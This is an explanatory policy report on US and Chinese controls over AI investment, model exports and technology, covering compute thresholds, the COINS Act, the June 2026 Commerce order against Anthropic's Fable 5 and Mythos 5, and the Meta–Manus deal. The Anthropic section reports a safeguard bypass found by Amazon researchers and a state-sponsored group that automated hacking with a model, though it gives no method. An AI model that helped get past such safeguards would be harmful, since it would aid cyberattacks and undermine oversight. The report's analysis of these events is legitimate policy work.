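| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Not banned on this ground | The developer intends the system for one of these uses |
| Computing power used in training, whatever the use | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
| Computing power, if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations |

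The first two rows distinguish between what a system is designed to do and what its maker intends it to be used for. Suppose a Chinese company builds an image-recognition system with features for both factory inspection and target identification. If it intends to sell only to factories, an American investor has to report the deal. If it also intends to sell to the army, the investment is illegal. The investor therefore has to find out what a foreign company plans to do with its product, and the company has a strong incentive to describe those plans as civilian.

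The rule has an exception for companies that customise or fine-tune a third-party model only for their own internal, non-commercial use, according to the National Law Review. Without this exception, a Chinese furniture maker that adjusted a chatbot to answer its staff's questions might have counted as an AI developer.

### Why a rule about end uses needed a compute threshold

The Treasury's first outline of the rule, in August 2023, defined covered AI by its end use. In July 2024, the Treasury proposed adding compute thresholds, and it eventually chose the lowest proposed figure for reportable deals.

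End-use tests work reasonably well for a company that makes targeting software, but badly for one that trains a general-purpose model, because it can truthfully say that it intends to serve offices and schools. A compute threshold covers such developers without anyone having to prove what they intend. The threshold is based on the assumption that more training generally makes a model more capable.

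The threshold is lower for biological data because models trained on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a dangerous organism, even though they are usually smaller than leading language models. A model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train. The rule would ban investment in that model, but an investor in a language model trained with the same number of operations would only have to file a report.

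Investors can estimate training compute with a standard formula:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change.

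DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. An American could have invested in a company developing this model, as long as they reported the deal and no other part of the rule banned it.

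The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, but only a small share are active. Someone who put the total into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly conclude that the investment was illegal. The formula also leaves out any training after the main run, such as practice on mathematics problems, and this later training has become a larger part of the work.

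The reporting threshold is low enough to include quite modest models. An 8-billion-parameter model, which can run on a good laptop, takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold for a ban was more selective when the Treasury chose it, but leading models now far exceed it. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said leading models took roughly 10^27 operations to train, 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing that a proposed safety law that would use the same figure would burden smaller developers.

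Chinese developers have fewer chips than leading American developers, but they don't need many to reach the ban's threshold of 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so investing in its developer would be illegal. Even the 750 or so H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the November 2026 chip rule could perform 10^25 operations in a little over a year. Because the threshold has stayed at 10^25, the ban covers more companies as training runs grow.

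### What Congress added in December 2025

President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on 18 December 2025. Until then, the outbound investment programme had rested on emergency powers, and a later president could have revoked it alone. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that ending it would now effectively take an act of Congress. The act also provides $150 million a year for two years, according to Dechert's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025).

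Congress added two sectors: high-performance computing (including supercomputers) and hypersonic systems (such as missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound). It also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) also lists Venezuela, but only while the Maduro government is in power.

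The Treasury may set the technical definitions for each sector and add other technologies, after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment, according to its announcement reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The COINS Act must be implemented through new regulations by 13 March 2027, 450 days after it was signed.

The act also narrows the programme by adding exceptions for American investors, according to Pillsbury's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that the Treasury's draft regulations would restrict only investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

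Several law firms at first thought the act changed fairly little. Covington (2025) called the expansion modest and found that some of the new terms had essentially the same definitions as the old ones. Skadden judged in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) that the act "largely adopts" the existing bans and reporting duties.

The new sectors and countries support that reading, since it is possible that none of them affected an ordinary venture capital firm. The 2025 rule already banned investment in Chinese companies that make supercomputers from advanced chips, according to a summary by the law firm Robinson Cole. Few American funds were likely to be investing in Chinese hypersonic missiles, and American sanctions already made most investment in Iran or North Korea impossible.

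Other lawyers focused more on the powers Congress had given the Treasury. Dechert warned that the department could broaden the programme in ways that might greatly affect investors. Skadden noted that the new regulations gave officials an opportunity to expand the restrictions, and Steptoe saw "significant latitude" for the executive branch. Within a year, the Treasury's actions had shown that these warnings were justified.

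### The draft of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to ban American investment in companies from countries of concern that develop any AI system ("super intelligence system" in the draft). The proposal would remove the end-use and compute tests for AI. The new definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, according to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China.

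The table shows how the current rule and the draft would apply to five imaginary Chinese companies, assuming the investment is large enough to count and no exception applies.

| What the company develops | Current rule | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads X-rays, trained with 10^21 operations | Unrestricted | Banned |
| Software that controls warehouse robots, trained with 10^22 operations | Reportable | Banned |
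| A chatbot trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Reportable | Banned |
| A chatbot trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| A small face-recognition system intended for mass surveillance | Banned | Banned |

The draft changes nothing for the last two companies, which were the main targets of the original rule. The new bans apply to companies with weaker models and civilian customers.

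According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. This is a good reason to abandon the 10^25 threshold, but it doesn't explain why the replacement should cover X-ray software. Officials faced a similar problem with computers in the 1990s and responded by repeatedly raising the limit. The Treasury could have chosen a higher figure, tested what models can do, or kept the reporting duty for everything below the ban.

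With a complete ban, investors would no longer need to judge a Chinese company's intentions, rely on its own figures for training compute, or worry that a harmless start-up might later train a much larger model. But the Treasury would lose the reports on permitted deals that show it where American money is going. It received about 100 of them, covering both AI and semiconductors, in the programme's first 21 months. If that number reflects how much business is at stake, a ban would cost American investors much less than the chip controls cost Nvidia, which may help explain why officials were willing to propose one.

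The draft would also widen the programme in other ways:

- **Sectors:** The Treasury used its new power to add biotechnology. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines, vaccines, biofuels, explosives or dangerous toxins, as well as makers of brain-computer interfaces.
- **Chips:** High-bandwidth memory and some optical parts for data centres would fall under the ban. Americans would have to report investments in companies that make any other chip, however ordinary.
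- **Companies outside China:** The rule would reach companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract or other means, and those whose main business activities are in China. Rhodium Group connects this with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American firm's investment there.
- **Listed companies:** A reportable deal would become illegal if the Chinese company or one of its affiliates was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
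- **American executives abroad:** Americans who run foreign companies would have to report certain deals that they knowingly direct. At present they only have to stay out of banned ones.

The proposed biotechnology ban is meant to do more than prevent weapons. Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), reports that the Treasury cited biological weapons, mass surveillance and the security of American supply chains. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the proposal in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) as a step towards making Americans' medicines in America. He objected to American companies helping China's biotechnology industry while laboratories at home "go empty". If a ban is meant to support domestic industry, there is no obvious reason to limit it to technologies with military uses.

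Lawyers still disagree about the size of the change. WilmerHale calls the expansion significant, while Wiley describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered, though it counts biotechnology and AI among the most important. Both descriptions are defensible, because the draft adds only one sector that Congress had not already named but would greatly increase the number of companies that Americans could no longer invest in.

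The power to add sectors has therefore mattered more than the first additions, as Dechert expected. But the Treasury's largest change to AI, a proposal to remove the end-use and compute tests, relied on a separate power from Congress to decide which technologies within a sector to ban. AI had been one of the three sectors since 2023, with a definition broad enough to include a spam filter, and those tests kept the rule narrow.

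The draft may still change. Comments are open until 7 December 2026, and Ryan Majerus, a former trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that it was "just the first step in a fairly long process". The Trump administration earlier abandoned the worldwide chip tiers after industry and allies protested. The draft is not retroactive, and the current rule stays in force while the Treasury works on the final one, so an American can still invest in a Chinese company that makes X-ray software, usually without having to report it.

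## AI models: the 2025 weights control and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The American investment rules use training compute to identify the most advanced Chinese AI developers. In January 2025 BIS used the same measure to control exports of AI models, but it never enforced that control. The government did restrict access to a model in June 2026, through a private letter to one company, without publishing a technical threshold.

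### The weights control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into tiers for chip exports, also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). By a formula investors use, a model with 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens would have slightly exceeded the limit (6 × 500 billion × 35 trillion = 1.05 × 10^26). Training it on 20,000 H100s would take about five months.

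BIS left out all models with published weights. It also left out any closed model less powerful than the best open one, presumably because a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. The boundary could therefore have moved without a new rule. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, weaker closed models would have dropped out of the control, even those above the threshold of 10^26. In January 2025, King & Spalding knew of no open model above that threshold.

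An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Companies from the eighteen partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them under specified security conditions. Officials would normally refuse applications to send weights to companies from other countries. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips subject to American law. BIS also warned American cloud companies about a route in which the US subsidiary of a foreign company pays for training and then receives the weights.

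The control applied worldwide, but it restricted only the transfer of a model's weights. A bank in India could still have sent questions to a controlled model on an American server, because the weights would have stayed on that server.

The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026 because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until that November. Officials who wanted to restrict a model did not use the entry, which would not have stopped foreigners from using the model.

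### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations so they could find and repair software weaknesses.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in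 the United States. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Americans also lost access, although the letter did not restrict them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. These were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version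 with more safeguards, remained restricted.

The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

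Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell the government about serious bypasses and to share reports on misuse with it before publishing them, and offered staff and computing power for government testing.

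The two controls were narrow in different ways:

| | Entry 4E091, January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Transfer of a model's weights | Transfer or use of the model |
| Which models | Closed models above 10^26 operations, if stronger than the best open model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Which developers | Any | Anthropic |
| Foreign customers who only send prompts | Unrestricted | Licence needed |
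| Companies in close allied countries | Exempt under security conditions | Licence needed |
| How it ended | Unenforced from May 2025, rescinded in November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days |

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had shown officials the bypass, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. On his account, the government reluctantly used the export control as a last resort because the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports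 that an unnamed official likewise told Axios the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Members asked about reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. Kessler answered that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such evaluations.

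Anthropic's descriptions of its models support part of this case. The company rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so if those safeguards failed broadly, anyone with an account could get similar help. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A hostile intelligence service can evidently do harm with access to a model, even without its weights. An ordinary rule would also have taken months to write.

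Anthropic replied that the danger in this case was small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It described the weaknesses Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. It later tested other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report.

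The company also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. Government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

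Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself, and a government that had just learned of one bypass could reasonably worry about others. But if the tests are right, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That account is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban on the version with the original safeguards.

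The government's motive for the order is harder to judge because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were in court over the label. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

### Is a model "technology"?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The first is the emerging-technologies part of the 2018 export control act, which allows interim controls. The second is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or serve their purposes. On either ground, the Commerce Department needed an item that the regulations cover and a transaction that counts as exporting, re-exporting or transferring it.

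The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. A model's weights fit this definition more easily than its other parts do. Rozenshtein regards the weights as the actual technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. The 2025 control also treated weights as technology.

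The letter named the models as a whole, which Mayer Brown believes was new. It did not identify the item for which Fable 5 was required. The multilateral rules have a similar test of whether technology is required for a particular item, and SIPRI found that general machine-learning algorithms mostly fail it. The American definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces it back to at least 1996. The similar Wassenaar definition lists the word with blueprints, diagrams and formulae, so it presumably refers to engineering models.

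Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software, since so many people had access to Fable 5. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic's customers could use the model but never had a copy to pass on.

### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

Suppose a Canadian student in Boston asks Fable 5 to explain a tax form. The model runs on a server and sends back text. This is a deemed export only if Anthropic has released technology or source code to the student.

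BIS's earlier positions make that difficult to argue. It explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The student does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had also issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. If the student had asked the same question from Toronto, the answer would have crossed a border but the model would not have. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

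The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities from its models this way. If a rival can reproduce much of what a model can do from enough of its answers, selling those answers begins to resemble transferring the technology.

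Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with slow, difficult work. By the same reasoning, a model's answer about tax should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

The analogy is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules but less so as policy, because distillation may be far more useful to a rival than reverse engineering usually is. But that danger comes from customers who send enormous numbers of questions. Limiting the volume of questions or requiring providers to detect such customers would address it without restricting the student model.

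### Controlling the answers

Another theory treats the model's answers as the controlled item, which avoids the problem of release. If a user abroad asks for the design of a controlled radar component and the model supplies it, technical information has left the country. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such an answer, because the law's definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it.

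The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the State Department's weapons regulations to test whether AI models produce information that those regulations control. They asked models from four leading American developers direct questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need a licence. The institute did not build anything from the answers to check their accuracy, so the test is better evidence of the legal problem than of how much a weapons programme would gain.

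Much of what a model produces is already public and therefore exempt. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and giving that guidance to one customer does not count as publishing it. Just Security calls the developer the most defensible choice of exporter, because the developer decides who may use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even for an answer a user obtained by trickery.

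Complying would be extremely hard. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. Blocking every topic on the control lists would make the model far less useful to ordinary engineers.

Rozenshtein thinks this theory arguably covers some of what Fable 5 could produce, such as help with attack software. But it does not fit the June letter well. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models rather than any answers, and did not specify a controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop. The theory supports stopping the radar design, but gives no obvious reason to stop the tax advice. Justifying a ban on both also requires the claim that the developer cannot reliably separate them, which the two sides disputed.

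### From military intelligence to every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Germans, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of negotiating it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

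Because the provision covers the risk of diversion, officials can argue that any foreign account might be a route to the prohibited user. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada under a false name, and Anthropic might not be able to tell that officer from a real Canadian. BIS used similar reasoning in its November 2026 chip rule, which required licences for Malaysia and four other countries.

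Yet the officer could claim to be American, or recruit someone who is. A control by nationality stops many harmless users, but a determined spy could still get around it. The chip rule also names the countries where BIS considers diversion especially likely, while the letter made no distinction between countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military-intelligence use had some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

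BIS normally uses is-informed letters more narrowly than it did with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters that require licences for dealings with particular companies, often in China, and that frequently precede a public rule. The 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD followed that pattern, and a general rule replaced them within weeks. BIS withdrew the Anthropic letter without publishing a rule on models to replace it.

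The emerging-technology justification also has a procedural problem. On 18 June, members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act before treating the models as emerging technology, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters do not require one. Kessler may be right about the letters, but it is still unclear whether officials can use one to avoid the act's separate procedure for emerging technologies.

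Sanctions law covers a wider range of transactions than export controls, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it would not have been a simple substitute, because Congress has barred the use of sanctions powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### Congress and the courts leave the question open

Congress had been considering remote access before the letter. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025), the bill's Senate sponsors acknowledged that the 2018 act does not explicitly address such access.

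Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used in June. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill partly as a clarification.

The bill was also written mainly for rented chips, and IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for that purpose. The bill might therefore leave the status of a chatbot's answer unsettled. After the House vote, it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. FDD Action was still urging its passage on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In November, BIS separately restricted rented computing power through an end-use control on the chips.

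Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded the export control act and also raised the protection for informational materials. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

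### Could a control on models be narrower?

Several proposals would replace private letters with published limits. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it in the temporary 0Y521 category, which BIS used for satellite-imagery software in 2020. All developers would then know which models need a licence. SIPRI proposes that governments name the end uses that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and add list entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. For the answers that models give, Just Security recommends strict duties only in the most sensitive fields, with some allowance for what foreign models can already provide.

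A threshold based on hacking ability would fit the June concern better than one based on training compute. But officials would have to decide whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. Without safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a limit that covered one would cover both and affect people who use Fable 5 for accounting or schoolwork. With safeguards, Fable 5 might fall below the threshold, but each newly discovered bypass would put that result in doubt.

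Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that could help with the second approach. It scores a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. Companies that sell models have an interest in low scores, so the scale would be more credible if government testers applied it.

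William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, doubts that any such arrangement will work for long. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that no technical fix is permanent and that overly strict controls encourage customers to buy substitutes and other countries to develop them. His earlier examples include computers, encryption and chips. ITPro quotes a software security manager as saying that security leaders are now wary of relying on models that a government can remove from the world market.

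### The executive order on voluntary cooperation

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary system. Developers may give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Chatham House cites reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that companies lobbied against it. The order applies to models above a classified threshold.

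RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials published legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models and demand information about them. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on the Biden administration's controls, also wants public standards. He told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the June letter had shown the supposedly voluntary system was "obviously kind of mandatory".

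Events later that month support him, since the government got a limited release from OpenAI without a letter from BIS. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described the restriction as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

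Cooperation with governments does not guarantee a smooth release. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, but the Commerce Department still restricted it three days after release.

At the July hearing, Kessler cited the executive order as the current framework and said he expected the government to develop more rules on releases, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the order's process now know that BIS can restrict the spread of their models.

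## China's controls on algorithms and rare earths

Like the United States, China restricts exports of some AI software, along with materials that chip factories need. It does so under two separate bodies of law. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods and technology. It also lets Beijing retaliate against countries that abuse export controls to harm China's security. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used this law for its controls on rare earths.

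China's AI controls come mostly from an older list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which covers know-how more than goods. MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), which announced changes to the list, states that its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and that dual-use technology falls under the export control system instead. Nobody may export the prohibited technologies under any circumstances, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The far more numerous restricted technologies need a licence, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

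### The TikTok algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, starting 45 days later. ByteDance was negotiating to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, three weeks after the order, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) added "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis" to its list of restricted exports, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts. TikTok uses this kind of technology to choose the next video for each viewer. ByteDance could still sell the business, but it now needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm.

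MOFCOM added 23 technologies that day, including drones, lasers, 3D printing and the design of large wind tunnels. Leng, in the *South China Morning Post*, called the changes the first major overhaul in more than a decade. Officials said the purpose was to regulate technology exports, while an analyst told the newspaper that Beijing was responding to American measures against Chinese companies. Both explanations are plausible. Wind tunnels had nothing to do with TikTok, and officials had probably been preparing such a long list for more than three weeks, but the timing and wording of the algorithm entry closely fit the TikTok sale.

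The entry also covered the technology behind recommendations in shopping and news apps, because it did not name TikTok. American officials later exempted such systems from the November 2026 chip rule. Beijing seems to have acted more to protect a valuable Chinese technology from a forced sale than to keep it from foreign armies. ByteDance did not complete the sale, and President Biden revoked the American order in June 2021.

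### How the catalogue shrank and may grow again

The catalogue later became shorter, with 34 deletions and four additions in December 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) reports that an earlier draft of that revision would also have narrowed a 2020 entry on AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, to cover only Chinese and minority languages.

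In July 2025 MOFCOM removed three architectural technologies, one of them a traditional Chinese building technique, and added the preparation of battery cathode materials, according to CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster. The table shows the number of entries after each revision. The last two figures come from adding and subtracting the announced changes, and the final one assumes that each proposed technology becomes a separate entry.

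| Revision | Main changes | Entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 23 technologies added, including recommendation algorithms and AI interfaces | 164 |
| December 2023 | 34 entries deleted, 4 added, 37 modified | 134 |
| July 2025 | 3 entries deleted, 1 added, 1 modified | 132 |
| October 2026 (draft) | 23 AI, 12 solar and 5 biomedical technologies proposed | 172 |

If MOFCOM adopts the whole draft, the catalogue will be longer than it was before the 2023 cuts. The additions tend to come from industries in which Chinese companies lead. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the battery entry as a sign that China is confident of its lead in that field. The solar technologies in the 2026 draft fit this pattern. A government that restricts what its companies do best will have more to restrict as those companies improve, even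 if foreign threats stay the same.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. WTOP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes Manus's product as a general-purpose AI agent that can write an app, research a market or prepare a quarterly budget. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

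On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the agency's statement was one line long and did not name Meta.

The agency used the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021, rather than the technology catalogue, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban under those rules on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI. The rules apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in a sensitive field, such as "key technologies" or important information technology. Control can mean owning more than half of the company or having enough influence over its decisions, staff,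 finances or technology. A full review takes up to 105 working days, though officials can extend it. They can also order the parties to undo a completed deal.

The agency gave no reasons. Zhou suggests that officials feared losing the technology, data linked to China and skilled engineers to an American competitor, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation. He adds that Meta might have needed permission under the technology export rules if Manus's algorithms fell into a restricted category. Officials could block the sale without settling that question. Investment review suits a general-purpose product better than a list does, because officials can judge the whole business without finding an entry that describes it. It also gives companies less warning, as Anthropic found when it received its private letter from the American government.

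Undoing the deal was awkward because Meta had already paid and Manus's employees had joined Meta, according to Quartz (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December, the date of the purchase.

Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials told two other Chinese AI developers, Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance in advance. The US Treasury already bans many of the same deals or requires reports on them, so American investors in such companies could face restrictions from both governments.

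### The October 2026 draft

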